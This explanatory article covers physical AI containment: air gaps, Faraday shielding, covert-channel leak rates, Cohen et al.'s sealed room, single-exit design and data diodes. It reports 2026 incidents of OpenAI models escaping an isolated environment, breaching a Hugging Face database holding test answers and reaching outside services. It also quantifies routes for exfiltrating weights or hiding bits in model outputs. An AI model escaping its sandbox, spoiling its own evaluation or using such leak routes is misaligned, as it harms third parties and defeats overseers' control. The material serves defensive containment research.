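# Physical Containment of AI: Sealed Rooms, Single Exits and Limits on Body and Senses

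## What it means to keep an AI in a sealed room

In the simplest form of physical containment, an artificial intelligence (AI) runs on a computer in a closed room. The room has no window and only one door, and the computer has no network connection. One person, the operator, sits at the computer, types in tasks and reads the answers on a screen. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a similar room in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, and other researchers have proposed stricter and stranger versions.

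People keep an AI in a sealed room because they may need to run it before they know whether it is safe to run. This hardly matters with most software, because testing it harms nobody. But Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that with a capable enough AI, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

Their illustration is a program that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only objective is a high score. It tries everything the game allows, including bugs, some of which let a player run arbitrary code, as human players have done. The program can then set its score to the largest number the game's score field will hold, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. A flaw in the software that imitates the game console might allow an even larger number, and by this point the program is running code on an ordinary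 server, perhaps one with an internet connection. None of this requires a hostile goal, because each step raises the score.

Containment means restricting an AI's surroundings so that it can affect the outside world only through approved channels. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) also calls this boxing or confinement, and describes it as a set of barriers meant to keep an AI from falsifying tests, gaining more resources, breaking into computers on the internet, or hiding dormant copies of itself in firmware, the built-in software that runs a device.

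### Walls and rules

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ways of controlling an AI far more able than people. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarizes his entry on boxing as "physical or informational containment, limiting sensors and actuators". A sensor is anything a system uses to perceive the world, and an actuator is any device it uses to move or change physical things.

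Physical containment restricts an AI through walls, shielding and distance, and by leaving out cables and limbs. Informational containment limits what the AI may learn from outside and what it may tell people. For example, physical containment makes the operator's screen the computer's only output, while informational containment limits what may appear on that screen. The summary of Bostrom's chapter at the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, gives the extreme case of an AI that receives typed questions and can reply only "yes" or "no". The essay *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* has a separate term, "output boxing", for limits on what comes out.

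An AI on a computer can reach the outside world mainly through networks, stray signals, bodies and people. Each part of a sealed room is meant to close one of these routes.

Networks are the obvious route out, since a connected AI can send messages, spend money and run code on other people's machines. The room closes this route with an air gap, which means the computer has no network connection to other systems. Babcock and colleagues warn that an air gap is harder to maintain than it looks, partly because developers may create connections themselves to get around a technical problem.

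Stray signals are easier to overlook. A working computer gives off radio waves, heat and sound, and these vary with what the processor is doing, so a program could in principle send a message by choosing its computations. This kind of route, which carries information although nobody built it to, is called a covert channel. Walls block light and muffle sound, but the room also needs a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that weakens radio waves passing in or out. The IEET summary also presents the radio problem as a warning. Bostrom has little against physical containment itself, but thinks it may have subtle weaknesses that nobody has noticed, and that a solid-looking box may make its builders overconfident.

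The third route is a body. An AI that controls a robot arm or an automated workshop can act on matter directly. The sealed room blocks this route by containing nothing the AI can move.

People are the remaining route out. The operator reads what the AI produces and later goes home remembering it. The door and the rules about who passes through it, and when, control this route. Some designs add a gatekeeper, a person with the power to release the AI or widen its access. No building material closes the route completely. According to the IEET, Bostrom considers a perfectly isolated system virtually impossible because any interaction with a human compromises the isolation. But an AI has to interact with the world in some way to be of any use, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* notes.

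### Protecting the world and protecting the test

Isolating an AI during testing protects the world from it. Isolation also keeps unwanted influences out of the test, so that the result reflects what the AI can do and tends to do.

The Mario program shows how a sealed room can protect the outside world but fail to protect the test. Suppose the researchers run the program in the room, and it takes over the machine and overwrites its score. No cable leads out of the room, so nothing outside is affected. But the researchers now have a score of two billion that has nothing to do with playing Mario, and if the program also controls the log files, they may not find out why. Babcock and colleagues object to relying on an air gap alone because it removes some channels in and out but does not protect the integrity of the test data or hardware.

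Their list of requirements for a container mostly concerns what happens inside the computer. The AI should have no control over logs or debugging information. It should be unable to read deleted files left on the disk, store information from one test to the next, or exchange messages with another experiment on the same hardware. Researchers should be able to rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same behaviour, and to restore the machine to a clean state afterwards. Concrete walls and copper shielding help with almost none of this. A sealed room gives the world strong protection but protects the test only partially, because it keeps outside help from reaching the AI but doesn't stop the AI from interfering with the measuring equipment inside.

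Both protections can also fail together. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and a more capable unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. The break-in harmed an uninvolved company and, because the database held the answers to the test, also spoiled OpenAI's measurement of what its models could do unaided.

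### Containment, safe goals and stolen weights

Distinguishing containment from the work of giving an AI safe goals requires three terms. Model training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its outputs improve by some measure. Reward is a score meant to express how satisfied people are with what the system has done. Reinforcement learning is training in which the system tries actions and learns to pick the ones that bring the most reward.

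Work on safe goals tries to give an AI aims that people would endorse. Containment restricts what the AI can do to pursue its aims, without changing them. Bostrom calls these approaches motivation selection and capability control. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) compares containment to solitary confinement, which cuts a prisoner off from the world but need not change the prisoner's intentions.

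Armstrong makes a good case for starting with the oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions. People can state the goal of containment without first agreeing on what is good. Libertarians, communists and various religious groups would each want to give different values to a safe AI that acts freely in the world, but they would all agree that a safe oracle should stay in the box and answer accurately.

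Hardly anyone who works on containment thinks it is enough on its own. Babcock and colleagues call it a tool for testing and developing AIs with more robust safety properties. Two such properties are value learning, where the AI learns what humans value and furthers it, and corrigibility, where the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. An AI with both would need no container, but developers are very unlikely to get them right at the first attempt. *Superintelligence 13* warns that boxing an AI mostly gains time, and that someone less careful may build an unboxed one in the meantime.

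OpenAI now divides the work in the same way. During training, when it is less sure of a model's goals, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, software environments that restrict what a program can read, change or contact. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend, becomes more important later, as the model gains wider access.

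Guarding a model's weights is also different from containing the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies and governments have reason to protect them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for buildings that would protect trained models from the most advanced state-backed attackers, using strict partitions and data diodes, which let data flow only one way. Some of this equipment would also suit a containment room, but RAND's design is meant to keep out thieves and saboteurs, whereas a containment room has to hold a system that may try to get out. A data centre that is very hard to rob can still deliver the AI's answers to everyone entitled to ask for them, as it is built to do, and a room that contains an AI well may not stop a burglar from taking the hard drive. The two tasks overlap when an AI might try to send out a copy of its own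 weights.

### Armstrong's bunker

Armstrong's version of the room is among the plainest and most extreme. The AI's computer sits in a Faraday cage filled with inert gas or kept under vacuum. The AI has no manipulators, and ideally little or no control over any apparatus with moving parts, because moving parts are a first step towards manufacturing, which would give it many clever ways to escape. High explosives could surround the cage, with a gatekeeper willing to set them off, and all of this could be housed in a concrete bunker.

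Armstrong expects "dumb" precautions to work better than clever ones, which is a more useful idea than the explosives. He writes that an AI might hack a very advanced electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs".

An electronic lock takes in a signal, such as a code or a fingerprint, runs a program on it, and opens or stays shut according to the result. There may be a signal that its designers did not foresee and that also opens it. Hacking is the search for that signal, and a very capable AI would search quickly, patiently and inventively. A concrete wall takes in no signals and runs no program, so an AI could get through it only by force, which requires a body. The two halves of Armstrong's proposal therefore depend on each other, since a wall is a poor defence against a robot with a drill, and a lack of limbs would barely hinder an AI that faces a computerised lock.

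Experience with software barriers supports the preference. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for the main products that isolate one program from the rest of a computer. Every major product had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut many of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then set AI agents to attack the remaining services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after discovering that an AI agent system had reached an outside chatbot from a training environment meant to have no internet access.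 When training resumed, OpenAI's policy was to allow no internet access at all. Each service it had kept open ran software that could be attacked, and leaving a cable uninstalled avoids that weakness.

Armstrong thought people probably already knew how to restrict an AI's capabilities, and that further study would gain little. The events of 2026 make that view look too optimistic for software barriers. It has held up better for walls and limits on an AI's body, though mainly because so few people have tried to run a valuable AI inside a bunker. Physical containment of this kind severely burdens developers. Babcock and colleagues grade containment by that burden, from light (about as much trouble as adopting a software library) to heavy (badly hindering the work or the AI's usefulness), and a Faraday cage under concrete is clearly heavy.

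According to Armstrong, an AI in a well-designed physical box could escape only through social engineering, by persuading or tricking somebody into helping it. He did not claim that the bunker would make an AI safe. The bunker also needs electricity and an entrance for the people who use it, and somebody has to design each of these openings in the wall.

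## How walls, shielding and air gaps stop signals

Governments have spent some eighty years trying to stop their own machines from leaking signals through openings like these. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell, the American telephone company, noticed that an encryption machine for teleprinters gave off electrical spikes, and that they could read the original message from the spikes at a distance. The US Army doubted that this mattered in practice, so the engineers recovered plain text from an army cipher centre in Lower Manhattan. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the fault in the same machine and read messages from a quarter of a mile down the line. This work grew into the field of emanation security, also known by its US codename, TEMPEST. Bell suggested shielding, filtering and masking signals with noise, and these are still the field's main tools.

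Those machines leaked by accident, but a contained AI might leak on purpose, and most of the old standards were not written for that case. The physical barriers are still the same, and the standards give measured figures for them.

### Cables and radio

Even with no network cable, a working room has metal running through its walls, such as power lines, water pipes and air ducts, and metal conducts signals even when nobody intends it to. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which covers rooms where US officials handle intelligence secrets, requires openings in the outer walls to be kept to a minimum. Pipes and wires that serve other parts of the building may not cross the room without special approval. A guide specification published by WBDG, an American building-design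 portal, requires each metal pipe that houses electrical wiring to have a nonmetallic section at least six inches long just outside the shield, so that the pipe cannot conduct information out.

Radio needs no opening of that kind. Changing currents in a computer's chips and wires give off radio waves, and these pass easily through brick and plasterboard. A metal sheet stops most of them: it reflects part of the wave and turns much of the rest into heat. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a US military handbook, measures the result in decibels (dB):

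SE = 10 log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

SE is the shielding effectiveness, P₁ is the power that would arrive without the shield, and P₂ is the power that gets through it. Every 10 dB cuts the power by another factor of ten, so 100 dB cuts it by a factor of ten billion. Since radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, a 100 dB shield weakens a signal about as much as moving the listener from ten metres away to a thousand kilometres away.

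The US National Security Agency's (NSA) requirements for shielded rooms include 100 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz (GHz), according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*. Meeting them takes metal on all six sides of the room. A design that follows only the general recommendations for intelligence rooms, which can include foil in the walls, would need substantial changes to meet the NSA requirements.

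Shielded rooms usually leak through gaps and fittings rather than through the metal itself. In theory, many common metals can shield a room to 100 dB if they form an unbroken sheet, but a room that people use has doors, seams, pipes and vents. A crack or an untreated pipe can act as a small antenna, picking up a signal on one side and retransmitting it on the other.

The Navy's engineers call doors the weakest link. A shielded door has to make electrical contact with its frame all the way round, often through rows of springy copper-alloy fingers, which wear and bend with daily use. The engineers cite an Army study in which two types of door lost up to 15 dB of shielding in as little as four months, enough to let through about thirty times as much power. Doors that seal with an inflatable bladder provide the best shielding, but they typically take seven seconds or more to open. During the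 Cold War, Americans who had to work in fully shielded rooms called them "meat lockers" and sometimes left the doors open, which defeated the shielding.

Ventilation is easier to protect, because a metal tube lets air through but blocks radio waves that are too long to fit inside it. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command puts the cutoff frequency of a round tube at 6,929/D megahertz, where D is the diameter in inches. Well below that frequency, a tube L inches long weakens a wave by about 31.9 × L/D decibels. A tube a quarter of an inch wide and an inch long therefore weakens anything below roughly 9 GHz by about 128 dB, and a bundle of such tubes can serve as an air vent.

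The NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) rates an entire room by its lowest reading. Testers measure the walls, floor and ceiling, as well as around the whole door frame, the ducts, the filters and any joint they can reach.

Without a shield, radio leaks have a short range but are fairly fast. *LED-it-GO* (2017), a paper on leaks through computer indicator lights, compares earlier experiments and gives radio rates of up to 4,800 bits a second over about 5 to 10 metres. In *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (2023), Park, Yoo and colleagues give lower figures of 1 to 400 bits a second over 1 to 7 metres, mostly with an ordinary mobile phone as the receiver. They consider Faraday cages a serious obstacle to such leaks, unless the building has its own authorised radio equipment connected to the isolated network.

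A Faraday cage is also much less effective against slowly changing magnetic fields than against radio waves. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of neurotechnology security, lists a method that carried data out of a caged computer magnetically. Distance helps a lot, because close to the source such fields weaken with the cube of distance, so doubling the gap cuts the field to an eighth.

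The shield also has to block incoming signals. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) showed that small computing devices with no radio can still receive radio signals. Someone outside an unshielded room could therefore send instructions to a program inside it.

### Light, sound and heat

An opaque wall stops light completely. Without one, light is among the fastest leaks that researchers have measured. *LED-it-GO* reports that a computer's hard-drive activity light can send up to 4,000 bits a second to a suitable sensor with a clear view of it. Park and colleagues put the rate at about 120 bits a second when the receiver is a smartphone camera. Under the rules for intelligence rooms, builders should therefore avoid windows where they can, and make sure that any window they keep blocks the view and cannot open. The remaining risk is a camera inside the room. A security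 camera pointed at the computer can pick up the light signal, and if the camera's cable leaves the room, it can carry the signal past the wall.

Sound is harder to stop. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center rates walls by Sound Transmission Class (STC), which is roughly how many decibels quieter a wall makes speech. At STC 45, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. At STC 50, loud singing or brass music is faint or inaudible. The suggested wall for STC 45 needs only ordinary construction: three layers of plasterboard, sound-absorbing filling and sealed edges.

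However, these ratings are based on what the unaided human ear can hear and, according to the document, are "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception". A sensitive microphone against the wall could pick up what an ear cannot, and a computer can make sounds that people do not notice. Experiments have sent data by sound over about 15 metres, at under 100 bits a second. In the 1950s, US security engineers found that soundproofing can even help an eavesdropper, because it removes echoes and gives a hidden microphone a cleaner recording.

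Masking and a vacuum both go further than thick walls. Masking uses loudspeakers or vibrating devices to add noise to the walls so that a listener can't separate out the signal. Sound cannot cross a vacuum, but the room's supports and any pipes can still carry vibration.

Heat is the slowest carrier. *LED-it-GO* lists a rate of 1 to 8 bits an hour between computers 40 centimetres apart. A few metres of distance, or a thick wall that warms and cools slowly, would smooth out most of the temperature variation. But heat can't be blocked entirely, because almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat that has to leave the room. The amount of heat the cooling system removes therefore rises and falls slowly with the computer's workload.

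### The power line and the pocket

A processor draws more current when it works harder, so the power line also carries a record of the computation. Builders fit filters to the line because it must conduct electricity and so cannot have a nonmetallic gap like the one in a pipe. The NSA requires these filters to weaken signals by at least 100 dB between 1 kilohertz (kHz) and 10 GHz. Under the rules for intelligence rooms, electricity should also enter at a single point, so that there is only one place to guard.

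The NSA's figure does not apply below 1 kHz, and no filter can block everything in that range, because it has to let through mains power, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second. A change in consumption that lasts a minute will show on the meter outside. Running the computer from a battery inside the room would remove the connection until the battery ran out. A dummy load could instead use whatever power the computer was not using, so that the total stayed constant, but this would be expensive for a large machine.

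The last carrier is anything small enough for a person to take out of the room. If someone walks out with a one-terabyte memory card in their pocket and the walk takes a minute, the data moves at an average of about 130 billion bits a second, far faster than any stray signal could carry it.

Objects carried across air gaps have long been a way to defeat them. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, a survey of attacks on electricity networks, mentions malware reaching isolated systems at military bases and on the International Space Station, especially by USB drive. It also lists infected drives as one suspected route for Stuxnet, the malware that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010. A drive that leaves the room can carry data out as easily as it can bring malware in.

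Locks, searches and device bans are the only barriers here, and they depend on people to enforce them. Park and colleagues note that isolated sites usually forbid personal laptops but often allow mobile phones with the camera and Wi-Fi disabled. The experiments show that such a phone can still work as a radio receiver.

### How much a leak can carry

Since barriers weaken signals and seldom abolish them, it helps to know how much information a weak signal can hold. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the limit:

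C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity, the most bits per second that any coding method can send reliably. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the band of frequencies that gets through. S and N are the power of the signal and the power of the noise at the receiver. This form of the law assumes steady random noise, and real leaks usually carry data at rates well below C.

A leak with a bandwidth of 1 kHz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.001, where the noise is a thousand times stronger than the signal, has a capacity of 1,000 × log₂(1.001), or about 1.44 bits a second. That is about 5,200 bits an hour, enough for about 650 characters of plain text, or a hundred words. At this rate, a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits), a plausible size for the weights of a large model, would take about 176,000 years to get out.

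If the room has a 100 dB shield, removing it would make the same leak's signal ten million times stronger than the noise. The capacity would rise to about 23,000 bits a second, cutting the time to leak the terabyte to 11 years. With the shield in place but 15 dB lost through a worn door, the leak would carry about 45 bits a second, some thirty times as much as it would at the full 100 dB.

The formula also shows why partial shielding does little when a signal is much stronger than the noise. Reducing the signal from a thousand times the noise to a hundred times removes only a third of the capacity. Once the signal is well below the noise, every further 10 dB of shielding cuts capacity to a tenth. Another 30 dB in the first example would leave about 5 bits an hour, and no finite amount of shielding would bring that to zero.

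Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of data centres in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They were working on a different problem, how inspectors could check that a data centre's owner was keeping to an international agreement. They designed a device to sit on every wire between the building and the outside world, where it removes hidden messages from the technical fields of the traffic and evens out its timing. They still call it "likely futile" to try to stop every last bit from escaping. They worry about a secret computation inside the building whose result fits into a very short signal.

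The largest leak left in their design is the data centre's ordinary output. A language model often has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and the choice between them can carry hidden information. They estimate that, with checks in place, each token (the word or word fragment a model produces at each step) could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. A cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak about 40 million bits a second. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the attacker controls every answer. The team expects that more exact checking could lower this rate. Their design does not cover leaks through radio, power lines or heat, which they leave to physical monitoring of the building.

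The table compares that figure with rates researchers have measured without shielding. The first four rows use the fastest results in *LED-it-GO*, and the last uses the estimate by Cankaya and colleagues. Each time is the length of a 128-bit key divided by the rate. A key is the secret number that protects encrypted data, and 128 bits is a typical length.

| Carrier | Reach | Fastest rate | Time for a 128-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
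|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | about 5–10 m | 4,800 bits a second | 0.03 seconds | 53 years |
| Light from an indicator lamp | line of sight | 4,000 bits a second | 0.03 seconds | 63 years |
| Sound | about 15 m | under 100 bits a second | over 1 second | over 2,500 years |
| Heat | 40 cm | 8 bits an hour | 16 hours | 114 million years |
| Permitted answers from a large data centre | anywhere | 40 million bits a second | under a millionth of a minute | 2.3 days |

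Whether a wall is good enough depends on how much information it has to keep in. A fairly ordinary shielded room will keep in a terabyte of weights, because that much data would take too long to receive through the remaining leaks. The same room may not keep in a password, and hardly any room will keep in a "yes" or a "no" if someone outside is waiting for it.

Park and colleagues list the assumptions behind these experiments: hostile software is already on the isolated computer, a receiver is in range, and nothing interferes with the signal. With a contained AI, the first condition may hold from the start, since the suspect program is the one the researchers chose to run. The second is difficult for the AI, because it needs an outside accomplice, human or machine, that knows where to listen and how to decode the signal. A guarded strip of empty ground around the building protects against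 every short-range carrier at once by keeping receivers out of range. The measured rates are less reassuring, because small teams of human researchers achieved them, and a very capable AI might get closer to Shannon's limit.

### The room in Appendix C

Cohen and colleagues designed their room around a limit on outgoing information. In Appendix C of their paper, they argue that a builder could stop the operator from sending more than a chosen number of bits to the outside world during an episode (one bounded run of a task). They need this limit because their argument about the AI's motives assumes that nothing the AI does can affect the outside world until the episode ends.

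The operator sits in a glass box at the centre. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. Airtight doors lead through each layer. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see its screen through the glass but cannot touch the hardware.

The operator types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass box, rather than on a keyboard. Blocking the one beam reserved for leaving ends the episode. The apparatus then disarms its explosives, fills the vacuum layers with air and unlocks the doors.

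Pressure sensors monitor both near-vacuums for a breach. If the pressure rises in either one, the system erases the computer's memory and sets off the explosives, destroying the whole apparatus with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues say the operator's job would be much safer than coal mining or space travel, but they give no calculation. A slow leak around a seal, an ordinary fault in vacuum equipment, could set off the explosives and kill the operator.

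The argument that the room is opaque rests on three physical assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only as matter waves such as sound, as packets of matter, as light (which here includes radio), or as gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only body and clothes.
3. The operator cannot control any emission from the body of particles that have mass and can pass through glass.

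Most of the carriers are then easy to deal with. The Faraday cage blocks electromagnetic waves at the frequencies that matter. No object can leave without breaking the glass, which lets air into the vacuum and sets off the explosives. The explosion would itself be a signal, so a deliberate breach would still send one message.

Sound and vibration are the hardest signals to block. Unless the room is in orbit, the glass box must rest on at least one solid support that crosses the near-vacuum, and that support carries vibration. An operator could signal by tapping on the floor or sending a measured amount of heat down the support.

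The solution addresses each term of Shannon's formula. The second assumption rules out enormous amounts of energy, so the operator cannot produce vibrations above a certain frequency. Very low frequencies are too slow to carry the message before the episode ends. These two limits bound the bandwidth, B. The section of the support next to the glass reduces the signal, S, by detecting each vibration and producing an opposite one further along to cancel it, as noise-cancelling headphones do. The section next to the concrete raises the noise, N, by shaking the support at random across the whole band. Cohen and colleagues offer the cancelling section as a strategy and do not work out the engineering in detail.

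They also consider some stranger routes for completeness. Neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, constantly stream through the room, and a human body blocks very slightly more of them than air does. In theory, detectors outside could use the missing neutrinos to track the operator's movements, but a typical person blocks one every few years. Lead on the outer wall would shield against muons, another kind of penetrating particle. The gravitational waves from a moving person are far too weak for any known material to detect.

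The room has to block signals from the operator as well as from the computer. The AI can talk to the operator for the whole episode, and it could persuade or trick them into tapping out a message that the computer has no means of sending.

The detailed argument covers the operator better than the machine. The outer vacuum, outer concrete and Faraday cage surround both, but the computer sits in the inner concrete wall, beyond the treated support under the glass box. Its vibration and heat could travel through whatever holds up that wall, so a builder would have to treat those supports in the same way.

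Cohen and colleagues proposed the room but did not build it. They call it elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. Appendix C does not describe a power supply or a cooling system. A working version would need both, and each would have to pass through two layers of concrete and a vacuum without becoming the easiest way out.

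## Why a containment room has one exit

A filter can protect a power line, and a bundle of narrow tubes can protect an air vent, but people have to open the door, and while it is open, the room's protection depends on whoever controls what passes through. If the room has only one door, one guard can check every person and object that passes, record the time and refuse anything not allowed.

In their 1975 computer security tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as an impenetrable wall with a door in it and a guard at the door. The guard needs a way to know who may pass, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove who they are. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from a fault. In a containment room, the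 guard would also have to check the technician who replaces a fan and the electrician who comes after a power cut.

The principle is also a reason to be wary of shortcuts. A system runs faster if it checks a user's permission once and remembers the answer, but that answer may be out of date. In a building, a badge might still open the door a week after its owner has left the project.

Saltzer and Schroeder's simplest example is a single exit inside a computer. Several programs share one memory, and each may use only its own section. A small circuit on the only path between the processor and the memory holds the lowest address the current program may use and the length of its section. The circuit checks every request against these two numbers and blocks any outside the range. Ordinary programs are not allowed to change the numbers, because a program that could change them would be able to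 give itself the whole memory.

A single exit is also easier to inspect. Normal use rarely reveals a flaw that opens an unwanted path, because people don't normally try such paths. Somebody has to search for the flaw part by part, which is practical only if the mechanism is small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder add that a guard should work from a list of what may pass and forbid everything else. If that list has a mistake, the guard usually turns away someone who is entitled to enter, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden visitors lets somebody through, possibly unnoticed.

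### The arithmetic of doors

Suppose that each exit has a 1% chance of failing in a year, where failing means that something gets through that should not. The room is secure only if every exit holds. With n exits that fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exit has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is about 18% with twenty exits and about 50% with 69. To reduce the total risk of twenty exits to 1%, a builder would have to make each one about a twentieth as likely to fail.

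Doors in series, one behind the other, instead lower the chance of a breach. An intruder or a smuggled object has to get through all of them, so if each of k doors fails independently with probability p, the chance of a breach is pᵏ. For two doors that each fail 1% of the time, that is 0.01%.

| Arrangement | Chance of a failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One exit with one door | 1% |
| Twenty exits with one door each | 18% |
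| One exit with two doors in series | 0.01% |
| Twenty exits with two doors in series each | 0.2% |

By these figures, twenty exits with two doors each are five times safer than one exit with a single door. Adding a second door to every exit seems to help more than closing nineteen of them.

A second door helps much less if the two doors don't fail independently, and independence is hard to achieve. Two doors may have locks from the same maker, open to the same badge or release together when the fire alarm sounds. Suppose each door fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that opens both at once. The chance that both fail is then about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% it would be if the failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

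Shared causes of failure matter less for exits side by side. If all twenty exits always failed together, the chance of any failure would be 1%, and if no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 20%. The figure of 18% is close to the worst case, whereas the 0.01% for two doors in series is close to the best case, so a builder can rely more safely on the argument for few exits than on the argument for many layers.

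Both formulas assume that exits fail at random, but an intelligent adversary looks for the weakest exit and may try more than once. A door that fails on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred independent attempts. A guard who sees a hundred attempts in one door's log will probably raise the alarm, but five attempts at each of twenty doors may look like ordinary mistakes unless somebody compares the logs.

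Closing exits helps less when the risk comes from each crossing. If a tired guard misses one smuggled memory card in a hundred, sending the same people through one door instead of twenty doesn't change the number of misses. But it lets the owner spend the whole budget on one door, with a better scanner and a second guard.

### Secure rooms and high-containment laboratories

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows only one primary door in a room for US intelligence secrets. The door has a deadbolt, a combination lock and an approved access control device. A secondary door, which people may also use to enter, needs official approval. Every outer door has an alarm and an automatic closer that cannot hold it open. The builder has to weld or otherwise secure any hinge pins that someone outside could reach, so that nobody can lift the door away. Where practical, the entrance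 should have a vestibule, which blocks the view inside and muffles sound.

The rules also cover openings other than doors. An air duct through the outer wall needs steel bars or a grille if its opening is larger than 96 square inches, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. Windows less than 18 feet above the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry. These limits help keep people out, but data can leave through much smaller openings, so the same rooms may also need shielding and filters.

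High-containment laboratories have a problem closer to that of containing an AI, because the danger is already inside. *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sorts work with infectious organisms into four levels by how well the precautions protect staff, the environment and the community. Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is the strictest. Adams's *Science Under Glass* describes a windowless BSL-4 laboratory whose only exit is an airlocked door like a submarine's.

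Staff go in through a series of sealed chambers, according to the trade-fair magazine MEDICA. They change into special undergarments and then a full-body suit with its own supply of filtered air. The air pressure is higher inside the suit than in the room, so if the suit tears, air flows out rather than in. On the way out, a chemical shower disinfects the suit before its wearer takes it off.

The airlock has two doors in series, and staff keep one shut while the other is open, so the laboratory never opens directly onto the corridor. An AI's shielded room would also benefit from an airlock, because a single door would leave a gap in the shield whenever somebody walked through. The shower is a good example of complete mediation, because everyone who leaves goes through it, whether or not anyone suspects contamination, so nobody at the exit has to recognise the virus. A containment room has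 no equivalent for information, because nothing at the exit can erase what an operator remembers.

Even a BSL-4 laboratory limits only people to a single exit. Air and waste leave by other routes, each with its own treatment. Exhaust air, for instance, passes through two fine filters in series.

The rules for intelligence rooms are requirements that an official checks before approving a room. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory, and recommends that each laboratory assess its own risks, because no single document could foresee every combination of hazards and precautions. Anyone writing rules for AI containment would have to choose between these approaches. Fixed rules make inspection easier, but they can cover only the exits that the rule writers thought of.

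### A one-way door for data

If a containment room must have a data connection, a data diode can limit it to one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre joins two computers, with a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. The receiving computer cannot send light back, so no software fault on either machine can reverse the flow. The diode is therefore one of the few pieces of network equipment that fit Armstrong's preference for "dumb" barriers.

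In an ordinary network connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and asks again for anything missing. No reply can cross back through a diode, so the sender has to add redundant data or repeat the message, and it has no way to check whether the message arrived intact.

The direction of the diode determines what it protects. If it points inward, operators can load tasks and stored web pages into the room, but the AI cannot answer through the same link. If it points outward, researchers can receive logs and measurements, but nobody can use the link to send instructions in. An outward diode is still an exit, because an AI that influences the logs could hide a message in them or write an entry that exploits a flaw in the program that reads them. The AI gets no reply through the diode to show whether an attempt has worked, which makes such attacks harder but does not prevent them.

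Installing one diode in each direction brings back most of the risk of an ordinary cable. The outside computers could then answer the AI's messages, unless a person or a simple, well-tested program checked what passed between the two links.

### How a closed system acquires exits

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to limit the number of exits. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, each for a sensible reason. Engineers use metrics to check whether a training run is healthy, logs record what a model has done, and authentication confirms who is asking for access. Logging and authentication are also security measures, and the checks at a guarded door depend on both.

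OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the results of attacks on these defences by the company's own agents. According to Business Standard, the agents ran on OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking skills and found flaws in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors what it found.

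ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's qualification that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors. A person watching might therefore have caught an escape through one of these services. But monitoring detects an escape only once it is under way, and a short message takes very little time to send.

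A 1% chance of failure is far too low an estimate for connections like these. If a capable attacker can get through nine out of ten such connections, a system with only one still fails 90% of the time. Reducing the number of exits from twenty to one helps much only if the remaining exit is secure. OpenAI responded by giving the models a stored copy of the web instead of live access.

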